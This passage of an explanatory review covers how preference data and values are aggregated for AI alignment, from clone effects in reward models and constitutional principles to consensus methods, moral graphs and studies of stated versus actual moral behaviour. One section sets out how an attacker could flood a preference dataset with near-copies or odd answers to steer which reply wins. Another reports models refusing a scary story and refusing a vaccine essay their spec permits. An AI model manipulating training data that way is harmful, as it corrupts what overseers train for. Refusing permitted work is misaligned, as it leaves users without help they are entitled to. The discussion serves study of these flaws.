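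The proof helps explain why extra food answers helped art. The simulated annotators have the same group sizes and preference orders as the population in the proof, where the second answer beats the third 64% of the time but the first beats the third only 45% of the time. If art beat food about 64% of the time and romance beat it about 45% of the time, extra food answers would create more comparisons that art tends to win and romance tends to lose.

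The test therefore shows that the effect can occur in a neural network trained on text, in a case designed to produce it. It used one prompt and simulated annotators, and it can't show how common clones are in real data. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and add that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would probably be more balanced. They also didn't train a chatbot with the reward model, so the test doesn't show whether one would talk more about art.

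The choice of space was another difficulty. The researchers estimated each region by drawing 100,000 random points from a very high-dimensional cube, and they acknowledge that many of these may not correspond to reasonable answers. Romance still ranked first when they used a space closer to the real descriptions.

### Later work on clones

Near-copies can also make a reward model contradict a unanimous judgment. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle in a constitution as a voter that compares answers. Even if helpfulness and harmlessness both favour one reply over its near-copy, the fitted reward model can score the near-copy higher. Ranking two such similar replies wrongly adds almost nothing to the training error, while disputed comparisons between less similar replies add a lot.

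In a linear reward model, which adds up fixed amounts for each feature of an answer, the same mistake applies to any two replies that differ in the same direction, however far apart they are. It therefore extends beyond near-identical replies, where it would hardly matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible models of a fixed size can also contradict unanimous judgments. Linear models avoid the problem in an idealised case where comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and the two answers are always equally far apart. This is a reason to balance the comparisons in a dataset as well as to remove copies.

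Another option, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that its basic form is a voting method called maximal lotteries. Under this method, adding a clone doesn't change the probabilities of the other answers. In the homework example, it would choose A both before and after the copying, because A beats each of the others 55% of the time. Developers who switch methods to avoid clone effects may therefore get a different winner even in data without clones.

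The guarantee may also weaken in practice, because developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) warns that such penalties may change which guarantees hold. Holliday and colleagues found that when the penalty is too weak, giving an answer more support can lower its probability, although this doesn't happen with direct preference optimisation.

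### Duplicates in real datasets

Published counts of duplicates mostly cover repeated prompts or exact copies. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) set aside 24,806 comparisons from public preference datasets for a final test, then removed 2,245 of them (9%) because their prompts also appeared elsewhere in the data. Most of the 24,806 came from two versions of the same dataset, UltraFeedback, so some overlap was to be expected. A repeated prompt is also harmless if the answers to it differ.

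*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, discarded a comparison if another had the same conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer. This removes exact duplicates, but a near-copy with one changed word would survive. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) filtered candidate answers before annotators saw them, using edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) and similarity in meaning.

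Some near-identical answers probably reach annotators. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescored several preference datasets with a separate reward model, which sometimes scored the rejected answer higher. The study suggests that some of the original choices may have been arbitrary or made between near-identical answers, though the reward model could also have been wrong.

To estimate the harm, developers would need to know how often an answer has a near-copy among the answers to the same prompt, and how often merging the copies changes which answer scores highest. Delemazure's exercises come closest to measuring this, but they cover small groups ranking four statements, while reward models learn from much larger datasets with more gaps.

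### Flooding a dataset with copies

Someone could also add copies on purpose. Procaccia and colleagues name manipulation as one reason to want robust training, although their experiment doesn't simulate an attack. In the homework example, a person who wants A to win only needs to submit another version of R and let annotators judge it honestly, without faking any votes. Someone who prefers R could respond by adding a copy of F, which R beats more easily than A does. With one extra copy each of R and F, R would lead again, by 0.562 to 0.540.

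To exploit duplicates, an attacker must be able to add answers, so the risk is greatest where the public can submit them. The attacker must also know something about the win rates, because copying the wrong answer can help a rival. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't stop an attacker who paraphrases.

Weighting by region would make such copies much less useful, but it would allow other attacks. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that carefully placed near-copies could take weight away from the original. In the square, the near-copy took 94% of the weight that the two answers shared. An attacker could add a slightly worse version of a good answer so that the original's results count for little. Isolated answers also get large regions, so an attacker could instead submit strange answers in empty parts of the space.

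These weights correct only for repeated answers, so none of them protects against one person who votes from ten accounts.

### Repeated principles in a constitution

In Constitutional AI as Anthropic first described it in 2022, the training software draws a principle at random for each comparison. A principle that appears three times in different words is therefore drawn about three times as often. If all 75 principles in the public constitution are equally likely, the five about honesty are used in about 6.7% of comparisons. Merging the five into one would reduce this to 1 in 71, or 1.4%.

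A repeated principle guides extra comparisons, so its effect is easier to predict than that of a repeated answer. Suppose one principle favours respecting a child's independence and another favours backing the parents' rules. If each appears once, they guide equal numbers of comparisons between the curiosity reply and the rule reply, and the two replies get equal scores. If the independence principle appears twice, the curiosity reply wins two-thirds of these comparisons and its score is higher by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The duplicate would then lead a chatbot that simply maximises the score to choose the curiosity reply every time, although nobody decided that independence should come first.

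Repetition has no such effect on comparisons where the principles agree. It may also be deliberate, if a developer wants honesty to count for more than convenience. In that case, listing honesty once with a higher weight is clearer, because readers can see the choice and object to it.

Developers could also calculate the weights automatically, using Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method. It was designed for combining AI benchmarks and treats each task as a voter, so it would be better suited to weighting principles than answers. However, the embeddings represent negation poorly, so the method might treat two opposite principles as near-copies and reduce the weight of both.

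## How are conflicting values fitted together?

After developers merge duplicate values, those that remain may still conflict. For example, one parent may want a chatbot to back her house rules, while another wants it to follow the child's interests. Developers can keep only the values that most people share, ask people which value is wiser, drop the questions that divide people, or keep the disagreement in the data.

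### Which conflicts are real?

Some conflicts disappear once people explain when they would apply each value. A parent might want firm rules for a boy who forgets his homework, but an appeal to curiosity for a boy who finds it pointless. A model could then follow both values, each in its own context. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that much disagreement about values is like this, because a single person living in a city faces different choices from someone with a family of twelve.

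Other conflicts are between slogans, which people can adopt for different reasons. People who argue that companies should have flat structures may want to hear from those with little power, or they may just think that hierarchies are inefficient. People with opposite slogans can also share a concern. For example, two parents who disagree about screen bans might both want their sons to take pride in their work.

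If two values do conflict in the same context, a further value may balance them. Klingefjord and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A balancing value for honesty and tact would show when each should come first. For the two parents, it might be to stay firm about when the boy does his homework and flexible about how.

Some conflicts remain after all of this. The woman whose interview produced the "Religious Adherence" card didn't want a chatbot to encourage Muslims in their faith. A Muslim user may want that encouragement, and a model can't satisfy them both. She kept to her objection each time the chatbot interviewing her offered a chance to back away from it, so it wasn't just a slogan for a milder concern.

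### Group-aware consensus

Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus to choose the statements for the public constitution. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software finds the groups and estimates the rates:

1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, scoring "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. It fills each empty cell with the statement's average and leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.
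2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together.
3. It sorts the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them best.
4. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together.

The estimate adds one imaginary "agree" vote and one imaginary vote against:

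$$P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)=\frac{1+N_{\text{agree}}(g,s)}{2+N(g,s)}$$

Here N(g, s) is the number of people in group g who voted on statement s. If four people in a group voted on the statement and all agreed, the estimate is 5/6, or 0.83, so a few votes can't produce a perfect score. Passes count towards N(g, s), so they lower the score as much as disagreement does.

Suppose one group has 80% of the voters and another has 20%. The percentages below are invented, and the scores leave out the small correction for imaginary votes.

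| Statement | Large group | Small group | All voters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should back parents' house rules | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| The AI should ask about the child before giving advice | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| The AI should want what is best for children | 95% | 90% | 94% | 0.86 |

House rules would beat asking about the child in an ordinary vote, but lose under group-aware consensus because most of the small group doesn't support them. The method is meant to stop a majority from pushing through a statement that a minority rejects, but it also prevents the minority from getting its own priorities adopted. A statement with 95% support in the small group and 50% in the large one would score only 0.48.

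Only the vague third statement would have passed the public constitution's cut-off of 0.723. The cut-off was the score Huang and colleagues had reached when they hit their target of 95 ideas. Across all 275 statements, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The cut-off also depends on the number of groups. With five equally supportive groups instead of two, a statement would need about 94% agreement in each, rather than 85%. The groups are also uncertain, because the average participant voted on only about one in seven statements, so the software had to fill in most of the table of votes with averages before it could sort participants into groups.

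Huang and colleagues point to low polarisation as a sign of common ground. Their index is one minus the gap between the shares of voters who agree and disagree, so an even split scores 1. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. But they acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Both parents could support wanting what is best for children, and the vote would show no conflict between them.

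Group-aware consensus also scores each statement separately, so it can't detect when two popular statements conflict. The public constitution favours the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" and also the one that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on it for a very scary story about death, it declined. The model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, which has no principle against scariness, wrote one. Participants had approved both principles, but nobody had asked them which should take priority when a user requests something scary.

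### How the moral graph works

Klingefjord and colleagues object to choosing values by popularity, by averaging, or by agreement across groups. They argue that people's values improve as they learn, so these methods select values that reflect a typical level of wisdom rather than the most advanced.

Their moral graph records comparisons between values. Each link runs from one values card to another and means that most participants who judged the pair found the second value wiser in a particular context. A context is a short phrase that a language model draws from the prompt, such as "When advising someone in distress".

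Value A counts as wiser than value B in a context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because it balances B with other concerns. Klingefjord and colleagues expected participants to find this hard to judge from two cards alone, so they had GPT-4 write a short story about someone moving from one value to the other.

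For the homework prompt, GPT-4 linked "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "When motivation is an issue". It first proposed an aim that both values share, achievement and personal growth. It then explained that the person had come to understand that curiosity can be the stronger motive. Next, it reinterpreted the items on the discipline card in that light. Finally, it turned the result into a story whose narrator sticks to routines, feels exhausted and uninspired, and then, after a chat with a friend, happily spends hours reading about astronomy.

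The software picked stories about values similar to each participant's own. Participants were asked whether the person in each story had become wiser, and could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". A majority agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom. They saw no such gain between curiosity and a healthy family environment, since both matter and neither explains the other. The graph therefore doesn't rank these two values.

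### Ranking the values

To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values that score well. A simple version of the calculation is

$$s(v)=0.15+0.85\sum_{u\to v}\frac{s(u)}{k(u)}$$

The sum covers every value u that people judged less wise than v, and k(u) is the number of links that leave u. The 0.85 is the usual setting.

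Suppose majorities judge discipline wiser than both rewards and punishment, and judge curiosity wiser than discipline. Only the link from discipline to curiosity comes from the study.

| Value | Links pointing to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Offering rewards | 0 | 0.15 |
| Threatening punishment | 0 | 0.15 |
| Inspiring Discipline | 2 | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.41 |
| Igniting Curiosity | 1 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 = 0.49 |

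Discipline has more links, but curiosity ranks higher because most of discipline's score passes to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring by referral, where you ask everyone to name the best person they know, then ask that person the same question, rather than counting votes for each candidate.

The result can depend on a single link. A healthy family environment would have scored 0.57 and ranked first if a majority had also judged it wiser than curiosity, even though nobody had compared it with discipline, rewards or punishment.

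Loops are a different problem, because PageRank can rank one value above another even when people have judged each wiser than the other. If a majority also accepted a story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline, for example, discipline would score 1.92 and curiosity 1.78. Klingefjord and colleagues expect loops where a question is really about who gets their way. They say their method has no answer for these cases, and suggest putting them to a vote or training separate models for different people.

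The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop, whose links the researchers ignored when they combined the results. About 4% of the time, they found no value that both sides could accept as wiser, so they left the conflict out, and the model would have to use its own discretion.

These results suggest much more agreement than one might expect on abortion, parenting and the January 6 riot. But 100 links connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, which leaves few places for a loop to form. GPT-4 also set the direction of each story. If it consistently ranked some kinds of value above others, its stories would rarely contradict each other, whatever participants thought.

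Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the ranking reflected relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added more links, but fell slightly when they counted direct votes instead. This fits their claim that the graph can identify expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, but the result covers only one value on one prompt.

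### Did people agree with the values or with the stories?

GPT-4 was told to write stories that made each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The plot can strongly affect which value seems wiser. In the discipline story, the narrator is already worn out before discovering curiosity. Another story could make the opposite change look wise by describing a boy with ten abandoned hobbies who feels proud of himself only after a strict teacher makes him finish something.

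The study had no control group that read such a reversed story, and none that saw the two cards with a neutral description. If most readers of the reversed story also said that the boy had become wiser, the link would reflect good storytelling. If most rejected that claim, the link would be much stronger evidence of a shared judgment. This test would take little extra work, because the software already writes the stories.

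Klingefjord and colleagues call the risk of model bias an obvious drawback and say that researchers still need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. They use stories because a bare choice between two cards might only record which one people like. A story shows participants the reasoning behind a change, much as citizens learn from each other in a deliberative assembly. After taking part, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

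The small number of judgments is another weakness. The 500 people read three stories each, so they gave at most 1,500 answers. That averages no more than 15 for each of the 100 links, and probably fewer, because some answers were about stories that didn't win a majority. A link decided by an 8–7 vote could easily point the other way with a different sample.

PageRank also assumes that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. This could fail if the two stories involve different concerns. Someone might accept curiosity over discipline because curiosity lasts longer, and kindness over curiosity because the boy is upset, but still think that an upset boy who has skipped homework for a month needs discipline more than kindness. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption "seems to hold" for at least one step, and they call for more research.

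The evidence is a follow-up question that 89% of participants answered favourably, but the paper describes the question in two ways. According to the main results, participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, then said whether their own had been placed fairly. According to an appendix, the question asked people with a less wise value whether they endorsed the winning value over their own.

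These are different questions, because someone can lose an election, call it fair and still think the other side is wrong. If the main description is right, the 89% shows that people accepted the outcome. That matters for legitimacy, but it is weak evidence of whether they changed their minds. The figure also includes people whose values did well and who had no reason to complain. If the appendix is right, the 89% would be much better evidence of agreement, even across several links, because the winning value may be some distance from a person's own.

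The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card shows why the difference matters. Under the winning card in her part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a further move away from ideology. But she had said that the Bible, not personal conscience, tells Christians what to do in just about any situation. She might have called the outcome fair, but it's hard to believe she would have called it a wiser version of her own view.

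### What consensus filters remove

Developers can avoid these difficulties by dropping the questions on which people disagree. The ETHICS dataset did this with thresholds such as agreement among four out of five raters, as Alizadeh and colleagues describe. But such filters remove the hard cases, where a chatbot most needs guidance.

A small panel doesn't reliably filter out contested questions. Suppose the public splits 60–40 on whether a parent may read a teenager's messages. At least four of five randomly chosen raters would still agree about 42% of the time, and the dataset would then present the question as settled. In about a fifth of those cases, the raters would agree on the minority's answer.

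An algorithm can impose coherence too. The method that Alizadeh and colleagues used to label moral scenarios without human help penalises contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A. It raised one model's accuracy on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS from 67% to 96%, but those test items had already passed the consensus filter. If two parents hold views that are consistent in themselves but conflict with each other, an algorithm that looks for one coherent set of labels would probably have to produce labels that match only one parent's views.

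Critics of consensus filtering argue that disagreement is information. *The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that majority voting treats disagreement as noise and silences minority perspectives, especially on subjective questions such as whether a text is toxic. It favours recording the full distribution of answers. If developers could see that 60 parents preferred one reply and 40 the other, they would at least know that a single answer will disappoint many people.

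In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for views that disappear when developers keep only the most popular reply. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed with Sabah and Sarawak. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI replies to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not.

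On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies had majority support, so keeping a single winner would discard a reply that most raters accepted. However, raters accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The 79% figure is therefore evidence that people often find several replies acceptable, but not that their choices reflect different cultural perspectives. The raters' written reasons are better evidence of such perspectives, and some give coherent local or practical considerations.

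Chua and colleagues also found that picking one winner per prompt exaggerated the lead of the reply labelled A. A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. Ties are common with three raters. If the software gave each tie to the first reply in the list, raters who accepted replies at random would produce about 56, 31 and 19 wins, so much of A's lead may come from being listed first.

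### Does keeping the disagreement help?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement when training a model to be less toxic. The numbers are changes in toxicity relative to a control model.

| What the developers keep | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
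| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Only items with full consensus | −0.039 |

Filtering for full consensus did worst by far, which supports the critics. But the average did almost as well as keeping every rating, and an average doesn't show who disagreed or why. So most of the benefit may come from knowing how strongly people leaned, and little from the minority's views themselves. The filter may also leave a model with fewer examples to learn from.

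Keeping each person's labels separate doesn't always help. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of hate-speech labels in which annotators disagree about the line between hateful and merely offensive posts. In this study, modelling each annotator individually widened the agreement gap on the borderline cases.

A chatbot also has to give an answer, however rich the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) suggests borrowing from courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions. A chatbot could recommend a fixed homework hour and add that many parents would start by asking what bores the boy. The paper also calls on developers to release each annotator's preferences before combining them, so others can study where people disagreed.

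Another option is to decide in advance which questions should have one answer. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators first mark each issue as "consensus", if a shared legal, scientific or ethical standard exists, or "pluralism", if reasonable views differ. An answer fails on a consensus issue if it makes excuses for harmful conduct, and on a pluralism issue if it omits important perspectives or pushes only one.

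This keeps contested questions in the data without treating every question as open. The first step becomes the difficult one, because people also disagree about which questions are settled, and whoever labels a question decides whether a chatbot should take a side on it. For example, Chen and colleagues note that people may see LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights in the United States and as a violation of traditional morality in many Arab countries.

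### Contradictions in companies' own rules

Rules can conflict even when one company writes them all. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms then have to settle the conflict at their own discretion. As a result, the written rules no longer determine what the model learns.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts using 150,000 random pairs from the list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, language models wrote a request for which no reply could fully satisfy both values. In one request, a user wants a punchy paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

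Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each reply favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using three language models as judges. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested. The judges found fault with all five replies in 0.7% of cases where the five models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of cases where the models disagreed most.

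Zhang and colleagues think this points to problems in the rules, since at least one of five very different replies should normally be acceptable. Some of their examples support this view. When a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, answering may break a safety rule and refusing may break the instruction to assume the best intentions, which leaves the models no fully compliant reply to learn.

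Other examples are less convincing. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues find a tension between this rule and the rules on factual accuracy. But since all five models responded the same way, they may only have failed to follow a rule they could have followed, perhaps by writing the essay and noting what the evidence shows.

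The judges often disagreed too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of replies. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. OpenAI could settle that question by adding an example to the Model Spec. But when both answering and refusing break a rule, clearer wording won't help, and someone has to decide which rule takes priority.

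## How well do stated values predict what people do?

A developer could merge duplicate values, settle the conflicts between them, and still have a list of values that nobody acts on. Psychologists and economists have compared people's words with their actions since the 1930s. They find that stated values and intentions usually predict behaviour, but only moderately, and that how well they predict it depends a lot on how researchers ask.

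Statements can predict behaviour in two ways. They can match the overall level, as when 80% of parents say they would try the curiosity approach and about 80% then do. They can also predict who will do more than others, as when the parents who are keenest on the approach in a survey use it most at home. This second kind of prediction can hold even if every parent uses the approach less than they said they would.

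### Hotels that refused on paper

For the classic study, published in 1934, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese prejudice. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to ask the same places whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

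LaPiere's study has serious flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, and almost half the businesses never replied. LaPiere, who was white, was usually with the couple, so the staff weren't facing the situation the letter described. He also asked about a whole group of people in the letter, while the staff had to decide about two polite, well-dressed customers in front of them.

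In this case, people behaved better than their statements suggested, so a gap between words and actions doesn't always mean that people claim to have better values than they do.

### Matching the question to the act

LaPiere's letter was much more general than the decision he compared it with. In a 1979 study of 244 women, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard measured how much this difference matters. They asked about attitudes at four levels of detail, then checked two years later whether the women had used the contraceptive pill.

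| Attitude the women rated | Correlation with using the pill | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 | 1% |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 | 10% |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 | 28% |
| Using birth control pills in the next two years | 0.57 | 33% |

The women and the behaviour were the same in every row, so the difference comes from the question. A woman who strongly approves of birth control may still not take the pill, because she uses another method or wants a child.

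The most specific question predicts best, but it reveals least about values. A woman who plans to take the pill for the next two years might care about her career, her health or her independence. Someone who collects values could instead keep the general question and compare it with many acts. If a value has a correlation of r with each of k acts, and the acts have a correlation of ρ with each other, its correlation with the total is

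$$r_{\text{total}}=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{k+k(k-1)\rho}}$$

Suppose that valuing honesty has a correlation of only 0.15 with any single honest act, such as returning extra change, and that any two such acts have a correlation of 0.1. The correlation between valuing honesty and the total across 20 such acts then rises to 0.39, because luck and circumstance affect each act separately and partly cancel out.

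In 2003, Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared Schwartz's ten basic values with sets of everyday acts that express them. Valuing tradition or excitement was strongly related to the matching behaviour, but valuing achievement, security, conformity or benevolence was only weakly related to it. They suggest that social norms explain the difference. Most people help their friends whether or not they rank kindness highly, so helping a friend reveals little about a person's values.

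Participants, or people who knew them such as partners and peers, reported the behaviour. Self-reports probably make the link between values and behaviour look stronger than it is, because people who have just said they value tradition may remember more of their traditional behaviour.

### From intention to action

An intention is closer to an act than a value is, because it is a plan to act. In a 2002 review of earlier meta-analyses, Paschal Sheeran found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. Most of the mismatch between the two came from people who intended to act and didn't, rather than from people who acted without intending to.

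A correlation can't show that the intention caused the act, so Thomas Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. Changing people's intentions therefore changes their behaviour, but only about half as much.

Economists study a similar gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* (2013) describes surveys that ask what people would pay for new products or for things that have no market, such as clean air. Hypothetical bias is the amount by which people overstate what they would pay. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical and actual payments from 28 studies. The hypothetical payment was on average 2.6 times the actual one, but the median ratio was 1.35, so a few extreme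 results account for much of the average. The subscription prices people named in PRISM-X could have the same bias, because nobody had to pay those prices.

If people overstate every price by the same factor, the ranking of the options is still correct. The ranking goes wrong when people exaggerate more for some options than for others, for example because one sounds virtuous.

### Money or someone else's pain

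Moral choices may produce larger gaps between what people say and what they do, because people have more reason to describe themselves favourably. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 decisions, the participant could spend up to £1 to reduce an electric shock to another person, and spending the full £1 prevented it. A random multiplier could increase the money left at the end to as much as £200.

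Participants met the other person, who was working with the researchers, and felt a mild sample shock. They then watched what they believed was live video of that person's hand. The clips showed real shocks, but the researchers had recorded them in advance.

Another 26 people only read a short description and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, while people who made the decisions for real kept £12.52. The difference is 2.05 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep any money, but everyone in the real version kept some.

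However, the two groups faced different choices. Readers of the description said whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The published average and standard deviation match a split in which two of the 26 readers kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. People in the real version had 20 chances to compromise, for example by paying 40p for a weaker shock. Some readers might have compromised too, given the option.

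FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested three more imaginary versions on other people.

| Version | People | Money and shocks | 20 separate decisions | Met the other person and felt a sample shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26 | Imaginary | No | No |
| Longer description | 63 | Imaginary | No | No |
| Computer task | 18 | Imaginary | Yes | No |
| Near-real task | 15 | Imaginary | Yes | Yes |
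| Real task | 20 | Real money, shocks that participants believed were real | Yes | Yes |

People kept more money with each step from the short description to the near-real task. In the near-real task, they kept about as much as in the real one, although they knew there was no money and nobody would get a shock.

Imaginary money had the same effect as real money once the rest of the situation was in place, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon their stated values only when real money is at stake. The sample shock may be part of the reason people in the real task and readers responded differently. People in the real task rated it 3.25 out of 10 for pain, while readers knew only that the shocks would be "painful but harmless" and may have imagined something worse. If so, the two groups could have had the same values but different beliefs about how much the shocks hurt.

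The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the near-real and real tasks. But it suggests that anyone who collects moral judgments could easily improve their data by describing the situation in detail and offering the choices that people would really have.

### Five mice or one

Psychologists often study moral judgment with trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with live mice. Each participant saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, a machine would give the five a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock.

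Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of the 83 students who only read about the same situation said they would not press it. As in the Cambridge experiment, imagining the choice made people more reluctant to cause harm themselves. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) found a similar shift in virtual reality, where people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several than they were in written dilemmas.

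A dataset that stored only the majority verdict would have been right about the mice, though, because most people in both groups chose to redirect the shock. Storing the percentages would have led to a prediction that 34% of people would leave the button alone, when 16% did.

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether students' ratings of ten imaginary dilemmas, collected beforehand, predicted their individual choices. The more a student approved of sacrificing one to save several, the more likely they were to redirect the imaginary shock, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (a ratio of 1 would mean no link). For the live mice, the ratio was 1.35, which was too close to 1 to rule out chance. They concluded that such dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

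Critics found that conclusion too strong because one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two links differ. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference directly and found it wasn't significant. Plunkett and Greene (2019) combined the students' ratings of both options, since the real decision was a choice between the two, and got an odds ratio of 1.56 for the live mice (p = 0.077).

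In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the study was too small to compare the two links and call it "far from conclusive". They still see good evidence against a meaningful link, because the live-mouse group was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74. But a group that size could easily have missed a real link with an odds ratio of 1.4 or 1.5.

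Another weakness is that participants were, on average, 55% sure that no mouse would get a shock. Leaving out the most sceptical participants didn't change the results, but many of the others still thought the shock might not happen.

Students' answers to the imaginary dilemmas did predict how they felt about their decision with the live mice. Those who had approved more of sacrificing one to save several had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. Their answers captured a difference in values that a log of button presses wouldn't show, since two people can press the same button and feel differently about it.

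### Later experiments with people

Later studies used people instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants faced three people wired to a shock machine. Two of the three would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third, and this time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. Bostyn calls the link "only very modest" in the essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

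Participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. If, say, 80% of people redirect the shock each time, two unrelated choices would differ 32% of the time, so the switch rate is consistent with this claim.

The participants' reasons suggest that they had settled views, though a developer who had only their two decisions might think they had none. Most of those who changed their choice wanted to spread the pain fairly, so they spared whoever had suffered the first time. Other participants thought that two people who suffer together have each other for company. Neither reason appears in the standard trolley problem, which offers a choice between reducing total harm and refusing to cause it.

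Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used a trolley game in which the harm was lost money instead of pain. The trolley destroys other participants' $1 bonuses, and the player can divert it to a track with more or fewer bonuses. The 301 players had answered six imaginary life-and-death dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the fewest deaths were about 13 percentage points more likely to always minimize lost bonuses. That is a good result given the long gap and such a different kind of harm.

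The link was weaker, at 7 points, when somebody would lose money either way. Players who had once let the larger number die were also more likely to let more bonuses go, but only about 14 people made that choice in the new game, which is too few to conclude much from.

Dickinson describes the results of the mouse experiments, which now include a 2025 replication, as mixed. The newer studies suggest a weak to moderate link between imagined and real moral choices. In Dickinson's game the player's own dollar was safe, so the game can't show how well people's answers about imagined choices predict their behaviour when doing the right thing costs them money.

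### Which record is wrong?

When a person's words and actions differ, either could be the poorer record of what the person values. It depends on why they differ.

**The question was too general.** A survey answer and a record of behavior can both be accurate even when they seem to conflict. A parent can value a child's independence and still forbid a ten-year-old to cycle along a main road. The survey never asked about busy roads, so the ban is not evidence against the value. More specific questions, or a longer record of the parent's decisions, would remove the apparent conflict.

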